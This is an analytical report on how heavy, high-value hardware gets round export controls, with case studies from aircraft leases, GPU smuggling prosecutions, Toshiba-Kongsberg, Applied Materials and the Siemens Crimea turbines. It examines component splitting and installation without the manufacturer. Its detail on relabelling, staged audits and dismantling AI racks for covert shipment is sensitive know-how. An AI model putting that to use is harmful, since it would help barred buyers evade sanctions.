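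Balli Aviation pleaded guilty in February 2010 to conspiring to export three 747s without a licence and to violating the temporary order. The court fined it $2 million. Balli Aviation and its parent also agreed to a civil penalty of $15 million, of which the government suspended $2 million. The total to pay was therefore $15 million, about a tenth of the value of the first three aircraft. According to Balli's statement, none of its directors, officers or employees took on personal liability, so they fared much better than the people in the case of the single turbine, even though the aircraft were worth $142 million.

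The conspiracy count in Balli's guilty plea begins in October 2007, but the civil allegations, which Balli settled without admitting or denying them, go back to October 2005. Balli said the settlement did not imply that it had sold the aircraft, or meant to sell them, in breach of American sanctions. It also noted that neither Britain nor the European Union restricted trade in civil aviation with Iran. The American case did not depend on a sale, however, because the charge was that Balli had caused the aircraft to be exported and had then made lease arrangements that let the airline fly them in and out of Iran.

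Mahan reportedly obtained Boeing 777s as well in 2025, but the Balli case has a guilty plea behind it and is better evidence.

Aircraft only partly test the claim that weight makes hardware hard to divert, because a 747 can be flown to its destination while a server rack has to be shipped. The paperwork is more comparable. Companies lease computers as routinely as airlines lease aircraft, so a server's owner, the company that rents it and the people who use it can all be different.

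### AI hardware sold through Houston, Los Angeles and Taiwan

The AI case with the firmest evidence is Operation Gatekeeper, an American investigation based in Houston. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Hsu had certified that the GPUs would stay in the United States.

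According to court documents that The Wire China examined, a firm called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit of the same amount on a $55.6 million order for 300 eight-GPU boards. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions, with 32 boards in the first shipment. The full order contained 2,400 GPUs, about as many as 33 NVL72 racks hold.

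Hsu's plea does not settle the allegations against two other men. Fanyue Gong owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan runs the American subsidiary of a Chinese IT company. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates obtained GPUs through straw buyers, who said the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries to which exports needed no licence. Prosecutors also allege that, before the goods left the country, workers in several American warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels with the name SANDKYAN, a company that does not exist, and that the shipping papers listed the contents as generic computer parts.

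Size could matter more in a scheme like this, because the scheme depends on lying about the goods as well as the buyer. Hsu's papers described some of the GPUs as "adapters", which might be believable for a box of circuit boards but not for a 1.5-tonne cabinet. But they also used the description "computer servers", which would be close to the truth for a full rack.

Yuan allegedly helped find people to inspect the relabelled GPUs for a logistics company in Hong Kong, and agreed to tell them not to say the goods were going to China. After federal authorities detained some of the equipment, he allegedly discussed what story might get it released. The authorities seized more than $50 million worth of GPUs in the operation. If that figure and the $160 million refer to the same goods, the authorities seized just under a third of them by value.

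Greg Lui's alleged scheme ran through Malaysia and Singapore. Prosecutors say that in 2023 and 2024 he and others used his California company, EarthMade Computer, to buy restricted servers, and submitted false documents naming permitted users and destinations. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one transaction in which Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and arranged their shipment from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. One of his alleged partners later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China.

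Those servers cost about $281,000 each, which suggests eight-GPU machines. If each weighed 155 kg in its box, like the Supermicro B200 server, the shipment weighed 4.2 tonnes, more than two crated NVL72 racks together. The servers could be lifted separately, but a freight company still carried all of them across the Pacific. At the same price per server, $300 million would buy more than 1,000.

The payments look more suspicious than the shipments. EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in the first ten months of 2024. Shipping companies normally move servers for customers rather than buy them. An FBI official quoted in the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) went further, alleging that Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government.

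In one Taiwanese case, the false buyer had to pass a physical inspection. On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people over the sale of 130 servers with B300 GPUs. EconoTimes reports that 74 of the servers allegedly entered China. Domino Theory's *Taiwan chip smuggling indictments raise questions about corporate compliance and legal loopholes* reports that Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary sold the servers through a distributor to Flying Tiger Tech. False paperwork stated that the servers would stay in Taiwan, according to TNW's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*.

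The nine accused include a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two sales managers from Supermicro's Taiwan office. Eight face charges of breach of trust and forgery, while prosecutors accuse the ninth of siphoning money from a company connected to the case. That may be why Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) counts only eight.

Supermicro's Taiwanese branch requires an in-person audit for orders of eight or more of these servers, according to TNW (2026). Prosecutors say the Nvidia manager, surnamed Chang, and one of the Supermicro employees staged the audit. The colleagues who went with them to the data centre allegedly did not know that Flying Tiger had rented too little space for the servers. Chang declared the audit finished, and Supermicro approved the sale.

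The size of the equipment could have exposed the scheme. The 130 servers held 1,040 GPUs, which would draw about a megawatt even at the 1,000 watts each of the older B200, and the servers needed a large room with enough cooling. Anyone who compared the lease with the order would have seen that they didn't match. An inspector can measure whether a site is suitable for large equipment, but this helps little if the person in charge of measuring is part of the scheme.

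The servers allegedly travelled through Japan and Indonesia. That detail comes from an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Nvidia and Supermicro Executives Charged in AI Chip Smuggling Scheme to China* (2026), so it needs some caution. The same summary calls the Nvidia and Supermicro defendants "high-level executives", although they were branch-office managers. Keelung's prosecutors began investigating a couple of months after the American indictment in the Supermicro case, and the indictment is more likely to have prompted them than somebody noticing the machines in transit.

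The 74 servers that allegedly reached China hold as many GPUs as eight NVL72 racks. But the prosecutors in Houston, Los Angeles and Keelung describe boards and servers, not racks, and Lui's alleged scheme took place before the NVL72 was widely available. These cases are good evidence that smugglers can move tonnes of AI hardware in pieces of about 200 kg or less, but evidence about single pieces weighing more than a tonne has to come from the older cases.

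### Where the AI prosecutions stand

| Defendants | Goods | Declared user or destination | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global | H100 and H200 GPUs | United States | Guilty pleas in October 2025; court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026 |
| Gong and Yuan | H100 and H200 GPUs | United States and permitted countries | Judge postponed the trial in June 2026 |
| Lui | Over $300 million of servers | Permitted users, through Malaysia and Singapore | Arrested on 1 October 2026 |
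| Nine people in Taiwan | 130 B300 servers | Flying Tiger Tech, Taiwan | Indicted on 24 August 2026 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | 1,250 servers ordered, no sale completed | Two Thai companies | Charged in March 2026 |

In another case, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment on 8 December 2026 alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working on Megaspeed's behalf had conspired to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Five days earlier, Huang had told senators he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. The indictment is an accusation too, but it makes his statement harder to rely on.

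President Trump's policy on chip sales to China has complicated the case against Gong and Yuan, though the dispute does not concern how they allegedly moved the goods. Hours after prosecutors announced the charges in December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. The defence argued that more information about Trump's dealings with Nvidia and China might help to prove a client's innocence. Prosecutors replied that the exports had still needed a licence at the time. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reported that in early June 2026 the judge, Kenneth Hoyt, ordered the government to give the defence unpublished White House material on the policy and indicated that he would dismiss the case if it refused. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported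 that he withdrew the order on 15 June, the day the trial had been due to start. He also delayed the trial.

EconoTimes mentions "one decision excluding key evidence" among the five American prosecutions it covers, but it doesn't name the case or describe the evidence, so readers can't tell which allegations the evidence supported. Hoyt's June order doesn't fit that description, because it concerned what prosecutors had to give the defence rather than what a jury could hear, and he withdrew it within weeks.

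## Shipping large equipment as separate parts

Someone moving a system larger than the boards and servers in these prosecutions can use component splitting, which means shipping the system in pieces of similar size to those items and assembling it at the destination. They can take a finished system apart, or they can buy the parts from different suppliers so that no single seller has to see the whole system.

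Dismantling a system means paying for labour both to take it apart and to rebuild it, and parts can break each time somebody handles them, but the parts have already worked together. Buying parts separately avoids the labour of dismantling, and each part can travel in its maker's own packaging. However, the buyer needs enough engineering knowledge to order the right parts, and may discover only at the destination that they don't work together. Either method may void a warranty, but this matters very little to a barred buyer because the maker is unlikely to honour a warranty on a diverted machine.

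Makers of large machines often ship them in parts and assemble them at the customer's site, so several crates of parts are not suspicious in themselves.

### Milling machines from Japan, controllers from Norway

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought four giant machines for cutting ship propellers from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba. The computers that guided them came from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker. Both sales broke the rules of Cocom, the committee through which the United States, Japan and most NATO countries coordinated controls on exports to Communist countries.

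Cocom barred its members from selling the Soviet Union milling machines that could move along more than two axes at once. Cutting a propeller blade accurately takes more than two because its surface is twisted. The four machines in the Toshiba-Kongsberg case had nine. Each was two storeys high and weighed 100 to 120 tonnes, according to Wicken (1988), in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* ("Quiet propeller in a political storm"), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives more than 220,000 kg, but this is probably a mistake for pounds, since 220,000 pounds is almost exactly 100 tonnes. Together the four machines cost about $17 million, or roughly $39 per kilogram. An NVL72 in its crate is worth about 80 times as much per kilogram.

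The deal began in late 1979 or early 1980, when the Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki found Toshiba Machine, but the large trading house C. Itoh took over the sale because export officials were already watching Wako Koeki over its trade with Vietnam. The Soviet negotiators insisted that the controllers come from Kongsberg, and that both it and Toshiba Machine supply equipment above the permitted standard.

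*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) lists five contracts, all negotiated in 1981. C. Itoh agreed to deliver four "unspecified" milling machines, with service and spare parts for five years. Kongsberg's trading company sold Tekmashimport a controller and a service agreement. In a third contract, Kongsberg agreed to send the controllers to Toshiba Machine, which would install them before shipment. The last two were for finder's fees to Wako Koeki.

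Both companies then lied to their governments about what the equipment could do. Toshiba Machine applied in May 1981 to export a two-axis model, the TDP 70/110, to an electric utility in Leningrad. Nobody at the Japanese trade ministry questioned the application, although that model did not appear in Toshiba's sales brochures. Kongsberg said it was selling the two-axis version of its NC 2000 controller, but it supplied one that could handle nine axes. Wicken explains that customs officers in both countries checked papers and had no means of checking the goods.

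Both sellers knew what they were building. But because the system was split, Norwegian officials assessed a controller and Japanese officials assessed a machine, and each description made the other more believable. Unlike the sellers in most of the cases so far, the companies did not hide the destination country, but they lied about the product and about which site in Leningrad would use it.

Accounts differ on where the controllers were fitted to the machines. Under the third contract, Toshiba was to fit them in Japan, and Wicken also says they went from Norway to Japan and then to the Soviet Union. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the companies altered the machines to a lower standard for the journey, and Kongsberg employees converted them back in Leningrad. Both accounts could be true if Toshiba fitted the controllers in a restricted form. According to King's College London,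 Kongsberg's shipments were labelled "spare parts".

Toshiba Machine delivered the four machines to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and the first half of 1984. Engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips over 18 months to install them, and Kongsberg's staff trained the operators. The case is strong evidence that 400 tonnes or more of equipment can cross a border under a false description. Because the makers helped with installation and training, it doesn't show whether a buyer could manage without them. Toshiba Machine also sold the Soviet Union four smaller five-axis machines, disguised as drilling machines, for $10.7 million. All of these were running by late 1984.

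In one account, the scheme came to light because the participants quarreled. Wako Koeki dismissed its Moscow representative, Hitori Kumagai, who reportedly threatened to expose the sale unless Toshiba paid him. Toshiba refused, and in December 1985 Kumagai wrote to Cocom. Pentagon officials told Wrubel's sources instead that they had worked out the scheme from a series of clues. The size of the machines did not give the scheme away in either account.

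The criminal penalties were small. By the time police made arrests, Japan's three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired, so prosecutors could charge only the later supply of parts and software. In 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended sentences of ten months and a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The fine was less than a thousandth of the price of the first four machines.

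After the sale, Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with Communist countries for a year, a ban that King's College London values at over $100 million. It also barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools to the Soviet bloc for three months. The chairman and president of Toshiba, Toshiba Machine's parent company, resigned, although Toshiba said it had known nothing about the sale. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information to the licensing authorities. American politicians smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer in front of the press. According to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*, the agency briefed officials in August 1987 on strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba itself had been passing microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979.

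### The dispute over Soviet submarines

The claim that the machines had made Soviet submarines harder to hear added greatly to the scandal. The Soviet Union had learned from the spy John Walker that the US Navy was tracking its submarines by their propeller noise, and it looked for better tools. One Pentagon official estimated that the purchase saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development and would cost the United States $25 to $30 billion in new anti-submarine work. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that NATO could hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away before the sale, but from only 10 miles away after it.

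These figures are doubtful. King's College London found estimates of the damage to the US Navy that ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody had a good way to measure it. The shipyard had installed only two of the nine-axis machines by December 1983, so they can't explain any improvement before then, and American officials contradicted each other about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale. The officials also changed their view of which machines mattered, and came to believe that the shipyard used the five-axis machines for submarines and the nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba: Soviets Already Had Technology*, Toshiba argued that the Soviet Union already had French equipment for the job, though the company had an obvious interest in saying so.

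The machines probably helped somewhat, since the Soviet Union went to great trouble to get them and the shipyard used them to cut propellers. How much they helped affects how harmful the diversion was, but not whether it worked.

Machine tools with parts from several countries are still a problem for export controls. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) reports that in 2015 a Chinese company, Shenyang Machine Tools, supplied North Korea with two six-axis machines that contained controlled European software.

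### Chipmaking equipment finished in South Korea

Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-factory equipment, moved part of its assembly line to another country and reasoned that this changed the product's country of origin. In February 2026 it agreed to pay $252.5 million for sending equipment without a licence to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

The equipment was for ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Applied Materials already shipped these machines in parts when the trade was legal. It built the main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and sent them in several boxes. The outer enclosure and the unit that feeds in the silicon wafers came from Singapore, and the whole machine was first assembled in SMIC's factory.

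On 25 September 2020 the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to send such equipment to SMIC, and in December it put SMIC on the Entity List. Applied Materials had been preparing for restrictions since the spring. It now hurried to set up what it called a "dual-build" process, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) sets out in detail:

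1. SMIC placed an order, and workers in Gloucester partly built the modules.
2. Gloucester sent these to a subsidiary in South Korea, along with nearly all the parts needed to finish them.
3. Workers in South Korea completed most of the modules and tested them. Some modules needed no work and simply sat in storage.
4. The subsidiary sent the finished modules to SMIC, where they joined the enclosure from Singapore as before.

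The company did this 54 times between March 2021 and June 2022, with equipment worth $118.5 million. Two further attempts brought the total to about $126 million. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that the penalty was twice that amount, the maximum the law allows. It was also the second-highest the bureau had ever imposed, according to *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The company must also audit its export controls twice, and it could lose its export privileges for three years if it fails to complete the audits or pay on time.

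Applied Materials admitted the conduct and said it had misread the law. Its trade compliance group believed that enough work in South Korea would "substantially transform" the equipment into a foreign product, and counted labour hours to show this. Customs law uses that test, but the export rules don't. The bureau accepted that the company had misunderstood the rules, and pointed out that nearly all the parts had come from the United States for one Chinese customer. The company said it was pleased to have settled, and that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their investigations without action.

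The misunderstanding suited Applied Materials' commercial interests. While it waited for the bureau to decide on its licence applications, the company feared losing $112 to $150 million a year in sales of ion implanters to SMIC. The scheme differed from Toshiba's because Applied Materials did not invent a buyer, and its own compliance system recorded the shipments.

The case also suggests how much work it takes to divide the assembly of a complex machine. Applied Materials had to enlarge its Korean site, bring in a contractor and buy test equipment. The first delivery came six months after the government's letter, even though the company had designed the product and already owned a site that refurbished ion implanters. An outsider would presumably need longer. But the company was finishing half-built modules, which is harder than reconnecting working ones.

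### What an AI system loses when somebody takes it apart

Most of the value of an eight-GPU server is in the board that holds the GPUs. In the American cases, Hsu's order with Lenovo came to about $185,000 per board, while Lui allegedly paid about $281,000 per complete server. These figures put the board at roughly two thirds of the price, though the dates differ and the models may too. Even broken boards have value. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) describes independent repair shops in China that salvage chips from them.

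Hsu ordered only the part of the server that is hard to get, the board with the eight GPUs. Many companies sell the rest. The switch chips are also on the board, so the GPUs can exchange data at full speed in any chassis built to hold it.

In an NVL72 the GPUs and the switch chips are in separate trays, and the cables between them run down the back of the rack. The table combines Lenovo's tray weights with HPE's figure for a complete GB300 rack, so the last row is approximate.

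| Unit | GPUs | Weight | What it needs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU B200 server | 8 | 92 kg | Mains power and cooling |
| Eight-GPU board | 8 | Part of the server's weight | A compatible chassis with processors, memory and power supplies |
| GB300 compute tray | 4 | 29 kg | Power at about 50 volts and liquid coolant, normally from the rack |
| GB300 switch tray | 0 | 17 kg | The rack and its compute trays |
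| GB300 rack without trays | 0 | About 820 kg | The trays |

The 18 compute trays hold all 72 GPUs but together weigh only 522 kg, about 35% of the rack's weight. If the compute trays accounted for the whole grey-market price of $5.6 million, each would be worth about $311,000, but the true figure must be lower because the switch trays and the cabinet also have value.

A compute tray runs its own operating system, so with another source of power and coolant it could in principle work as a four-GPU computer. But it would lose the fast links to the rack's other GPUs, which justify the rack's price. Each Blackwell GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes of data per second with the other GPUs in the rack, counting both directions. A 400-gigabit network port carries 0.1 terabytes per second on the same basis, one eighteenth as much. The difference matters little for a model that fits on four GPUs, but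 a great deal for training or running the largest models, where dozens of GPUs have to exchange results constantly.

A buyer who wants only loose GPUs would do better to buy eight-GPU servers, since one who wants a working NVL72 also has to move the cabinet and switch trays. Splitting the rack reduces the heaviest piece from about 1,500 kg to 820 kg, or less if the power shelves are also removed. The heaviest piece containing GPUs then weighs 29 kg.

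The labour would be cheap compared with the hardware. If taking a rack apart and rebuilding it takes 200 hours of technicians' time at $100 an hour, the labour costs $20,000, or 0.4% of the rack's price. Breaking a single compute tray could cost up to 15 times as much as that labour, and a barred buyer can't simply order another from Nvidia. Nvidia did at least design the trays to come out for servicing. The harder question is whether outsiders can get the links, cooling and software working again when they install the rack.

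Even leaving the empty cabinet behind would save only about $8,000 in air freight, so the main benefit of splitting a rack would be that the boxes look like ordinary computer equipment.

### Servers reportedly dismantled for DeepSeek

Citing six people with knowledge of the matter, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* (December 2025) reported that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. The chips had first gone to data centres in countries that could legally buy them. Smugglers then took the servers apart and brought them into China in pieces.

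The smugglers reportedly waited until the equipment had passed an inspection. Companies that develop server equipment carried out the inspections, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). On this account, the smugglers paid to install the hardware twice, which makes sense only if the first installation gave them a valuable record that the servers were where they should be. The equipment then went through customs under false declarations, and workers reassembled it in China, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*.

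Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no "substantiation" of "phantom datacenters" built to deceive it and its partners and then rebuilt somewhere else (*Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*). It called such smuggling "far-fetched" but said it pursued any tip it received. This is weaker than a denial, because Nvidia would not necessarily have evidence if the smugglers had deceived the inspectors.

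The same Tom's Hardware article reports that the servers crossed the border in suitcases, but this can be true of at most part of the trade. If "several thousand" chips means 3,000, they would fill 375 eight-GPU servers. At 92 kg each, a server would need at least four 23 kg suitcases, or 1,500 for the whole consignment. A few lorries would be much simpler and would fit better with the false customs declarations.

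In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. The statement makes DeepSeek's use of the chips seem more likely than it did in December 2025, but the account of the dismantling still depends on The Information's anonymous sources.

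One detail in the story supports Huang's argument. The sources said that smugglers and their customers preferred eight-GPU servers to the NVL72 because the servers were easier to move discreetly and to maintain. If so, the rack's size and complexity deter some buyers. But these buyers still got several thousand chips of the same generation by choosing a different Nvidia product.

Other buyers were apparently not deterred. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a system with 72 Blackwell chips was installed in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, who used to control Megaspeed. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) identifies the system as a GIGABYTE GB300 rack that a company called Shuoyao had pledged to a lender. According to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026), GIGABYTE matched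 the serial numbers to a machine it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, but said it did not know how the machine had reached China.

Nobody has said publicly whether the rack travelled whole or as separate trays. If it travelled whole, its weight did not prevent the shipment. Shipping it as trays would have avoided moving the full weight in one piece, but someone in Shanghai would have had to reassemble it.

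## Installing equipment without the manufacturer

Even if the GB300 rack reached Shanghai in one piece, someone there had to connect it to power, coolant and a network, and then get its 72 GPUs working together. The manufacturer would normally help with this, and the installation claim is that a barred buyer can't do it alone. The Siemens turbines that went to Crimea are a good test of that claim for heavy equipment, because Siemens refused to help start them.

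### The Siemens turbines in Crimea

The four turbines were SGT5-2000Es, which burn gas to drive a generator. The buyer, Technopromexport, a Russian state-owned company that builds power stations, said they would go to Taman. Only a few kilometres of water separate Taman from Crimea, according to DW's *Siemens sells Russia firm over turbine scandal* (2017). Russia was planning two power stations in Crimea at the time, and sanctions barred Western companies from supplying them. Even before Siemens delivered the turbines, press reports suggested they were meant for Crimea. Siemens later said it had expected its customer to install them in Russia and had not known of any plan to move them, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Two ex-Siemens execs to be tried in Germany over Russia sanctions violations* (2025).

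The turbines had left Hamburg by January 2016, but Siemens delivered them to its customer only that summer, and they arrived in Crimea in 2017. In the meantime, the customer passed them to a second company with almost the same name, which was building the Crimean power stations. Technopromexport said it had bought the turbines second-hand and modernised them in Russia. On 21 July 2017 Siemens confirmed that all four were in Crimea and had been modified locally.

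After a gas turbine arrives, engineers have to set it on a foundation, align its shaft with the generator's, and connect the fuel supply, exhaust and control system. Then they spin it up, ignite the gas, bring it to the speed that matches the grid, and adjust the combustion as the load rises. The control system is the part most specific to the manufacturer, since it regulates the fuel and shuts the machine down if something goes wrong.

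Technopromexport found help from Interautomatika, a Russian supplier of power station control systems in which Siemens owned a minority stake. In August 2017 the European Union imposed sanctions on Interautomatika, which it said had contracts connected with installing the turbines. It also sanctioned the two companies that had bought the turbines and passed them on, and three people, including a Russian deputy energy minister. Two weeks earlier, Siemens had announced that it would sell its stake in Interautomatika and that its two representatives on the supervisory board would leave or stand aside.

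Russian engineers also knew this kind of turbine well. Siemens had a joint venture with a Russian manufacturer, Power Machines, which had built an earlier version of the design under licence. The engineers would still have that knowledge even if Siemens refused to send its own staff.

The first generating units in Crimea entered service in October 2018, about 15 months after Siemens confirmed that the turbines were there. The rest followed in March 2019, bringing the two stations to their full capacity of about 470 megawatts each. Both stages were roughly a year late. Some of that delay probably came from the difficulty of finding turbines, so the loss of Siemens's help likely added less than a year.

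The case shows that such a machine can be started without its maker. It is weaker evidence that the work can be done without scarce specialists, because Technopromexport had access to them. A buyer in a country without a turbine industry might have failed.

### Charges in Hamburg

German prosecutors charged five people in March 2024 over the sale of the turbines, including one who still worked for Siemens, according to the law firm blog post Duane Morris' *Germany*. The five had been under investigation since at least 2021. Prosecutors allege that they knew the turbines would go on to Crimea, which is essential to the case because exporting them to the rest of Russia was legal at the time. A spokeswoman for the prosecutors told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that the charges covered the sale of the turbines and their supply to Crimea between 2015 and 2017.

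All five denied the charges, according to the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press. Siemens and Siemens Energy, which took over its turbine business in 2020, said they were victims of Technopromexport.

In March 2025, almost eight years after the turbines reached Crimea, the Hamburg regional court sent two former Siemens executives to trial. It dropped the case against the other three accused because the investigation had not found sufficient grounds, and the prosecutors appealed, The Edge Malaysia reported. There is no dispute about where the turbines went or who ran them without Siemens, but what anyone at Siemens knew is still disputed, since the decision to hold a trial is not a finding of guilt.

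### Why installation came to protect the holder

Siemens sued in a Moscow commercial court in July 2017 to cancel the sale and recover the turbines. It also asked the court to impound them during the case, arguing that recovery would be extremely costly or impossible once Technopromexport had installed them. The court refused to impound them and later rejected the lawsuit. Siemens also again offered to buy the turbines back and annul the contract, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Siemens says all four 'Taman' turbines illegally shipped to Crimea*, but that failed too.

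The features that make a machine hard to install can also make it hard to repossess, as Siemens argued in its filing. While the turbines were still in their crates, the buyer needed installation skills that Siemens could withhold. Once they were running, anyone who wanted them back would have to disconnect them, lift 200 tonnes off each foundation and shut down a power station that served the region.

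An AI rack gives its holder much less protection of this kind. Technicians can slide out its trays without demolishing anything, so police with a court order could remove a rack in a day. But a Chinese court has little reason to issue that order. Lawyers told the Financial Times for its investigation, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025), that receiving and selling restricted Nvidia chips is legal in China if the importer has paid the tariffs.

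After the scandal, Siemens decided to supply new gas power projects in Russia only through companies it controlled, with its own staff overseeing delivery and installation. This makes sense for turbines because once the maker's engineers have commissioned one at the declared site, moving it is a huge and conspicuous job.

The same rule would protect AI servers less, because installing equipment at the right address prevents diversion only if the equipment is hard to uninstall. According to The Decoder, the smugglers who reportedly supplied DeepSeek dismantled servers that Nvidia or its partners had already installed and tested in data centres in Southeast Asia. If that account is right, official installation helped the buyer by confirming that the hardware worked before anyone paid to move it.

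### What a server and a rack need on site

The table compares two ways of installing 72 GPUs, as one NVL72 or as nine eight-GPU servers. The power figure for the servers assumes that each draws 14.3 kilowatts, the maximum Nvidia gives for its own B200 server.

| Requirement | Nine eight-GPU servers | One NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Up to 129 kW, which can be spread over several cabinets | 132 kW nominal, all in one cabinet |
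| Cooling | Air is enough for many models | Liquid for about 90% of the heat |
| Floor | About 142 kg per server | About 2.3 tonnes per square metre under the cabinet |
| Links between GPUs | Within each server, already on the board; between servers, ordinary network equipment | Nine switch trays and thousands of copper cables behind the trays |
| Software | An operating system and Nvidia's drivers | The same on 18 compute trays, plus software to configure the links |
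| Testing | One server at a time | Coolant, links and all 72 GPUs together |

The total power is almost the same, but the NVL72 draws it all in one rack. A data centre that can supply and cool 15 kilowatts per cabinet could house the nine servers in nine cabinets, but it could not run an NVL72 without new electrical and cooling equipment. Nvidia says that its GB300 rack fits into "modern data centers", which excludes many existing ones.

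Any competent structural engineer can solve the floor-loading problem without Nvidia's help. Raised floors in older data centres often carry only about half the load per unit area given in the table, which is HPE's rack weight divided by the footprint of GIGABYTE's version. But the rack can stand on a concrete slab, or on a steel plate that spreads its weight.

Liquid cooling needs more specialised work. Contractors have to flush the pipes, fill them with the right fluid and check every joint, because a leak can ruin a tray and dirt can block the narrow channels in the cold plates. But these skills are not specific to Nvidia's products, since data centres use liquid cooling for other computers and Chinese companies build their own liquid-cooled systems.

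The links between GPUs are probably the hardest part. The factory has already connected and tested the GPUs in an eight-GPU server, but those in an NVL72 depend on the connectors and cables behind the trays. A damaged connector or mismatched firmware in one tray can slow down or stop a job running on all 72 GPUs, and finding the fault takes experience. The companies that built the first racks had trouble even with Nvidia's help. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that they had only recently dealt with leaks, overheating, software bugs and faulty connections between chips.

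For the next generation of racks, called Vera Rubin, the server maker Supermicro offers a team that handles everything from the site survey to commissioning and later support. An authorised buyer can therefore get a rack running without employing anyone who has done it before, while a barred buyer has to hire people with that experience or let its own staff learn on hardware worth millions of dollars.

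Such people exist outside Nvidia. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, the Vera Rubin rack's trays, cables, cold plates, manifolds and other parts come from many vendors. Engineers at those vendors and at the companies that assemble the racks understand much of the system. Since 2025, Huawei has sold a system that links 384 of its own AI chips across several cabinets, so some engineers in China have solved similar problems on a larger scale. They would still have to learn Nvidia's software and connectors.

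Power Machines had built an earlier version of the Crimean turbines, but no Chinese company is known to hold a comparable licence for the NVL72. There may be a looser connection through Aivres, an American company that builds racks with Nvidia's GB200 chips. Some people claim that the Chinese server maker Inspur partly owns Aivres, according to 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Aivres does not publish its ownership, and even if Inspur does own part of it, that would not prove that Aivres's engineers had passed on any expertise.

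### Why grey-market buyers prefer servers

The "ready-built racks" in press accounts of the Financial Times investigation were smaller than rack-scale systems. Wu and Olcott describe servers with eight B200 GPUs each, about the size of a large suitcase and close to 150 kg with packaging. They came with the other components and software needed to plug them straight into a data centre. One Chinese company, whose name translates as "Gate of the Era", received at least two shipments of a few hundred servers each. The company and its affiliates sold nearly $400 million worth, which would be about 800 servers at the top price in July 2025.

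Industry insiders told the newspaper that the B200 was in demand for its performance and value, and because it was easier to maintain than the more complex Grace Blackwell systems. The smugglers who reportedly supplied DeepSeek also preferred eight-GPU servers, which are smaller and easier to move covertly. The preference is probably real because both reports describe it, though their sources are anonymous and dealers with large stocks of B200s have an incentive to praise them.

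It is less clear how much of the preference for servers comes from the racks' complexity, because racks also cost more. A GB200 rack cost 40 million yuan, or about 556,000 yuan per GPU. A B200 server cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan, or 375,000 to 438,000 yuan per GPU. The rack was 27% to 48% more expensive per GPU, so a buyer who knew how to install one might still have chosen servers.

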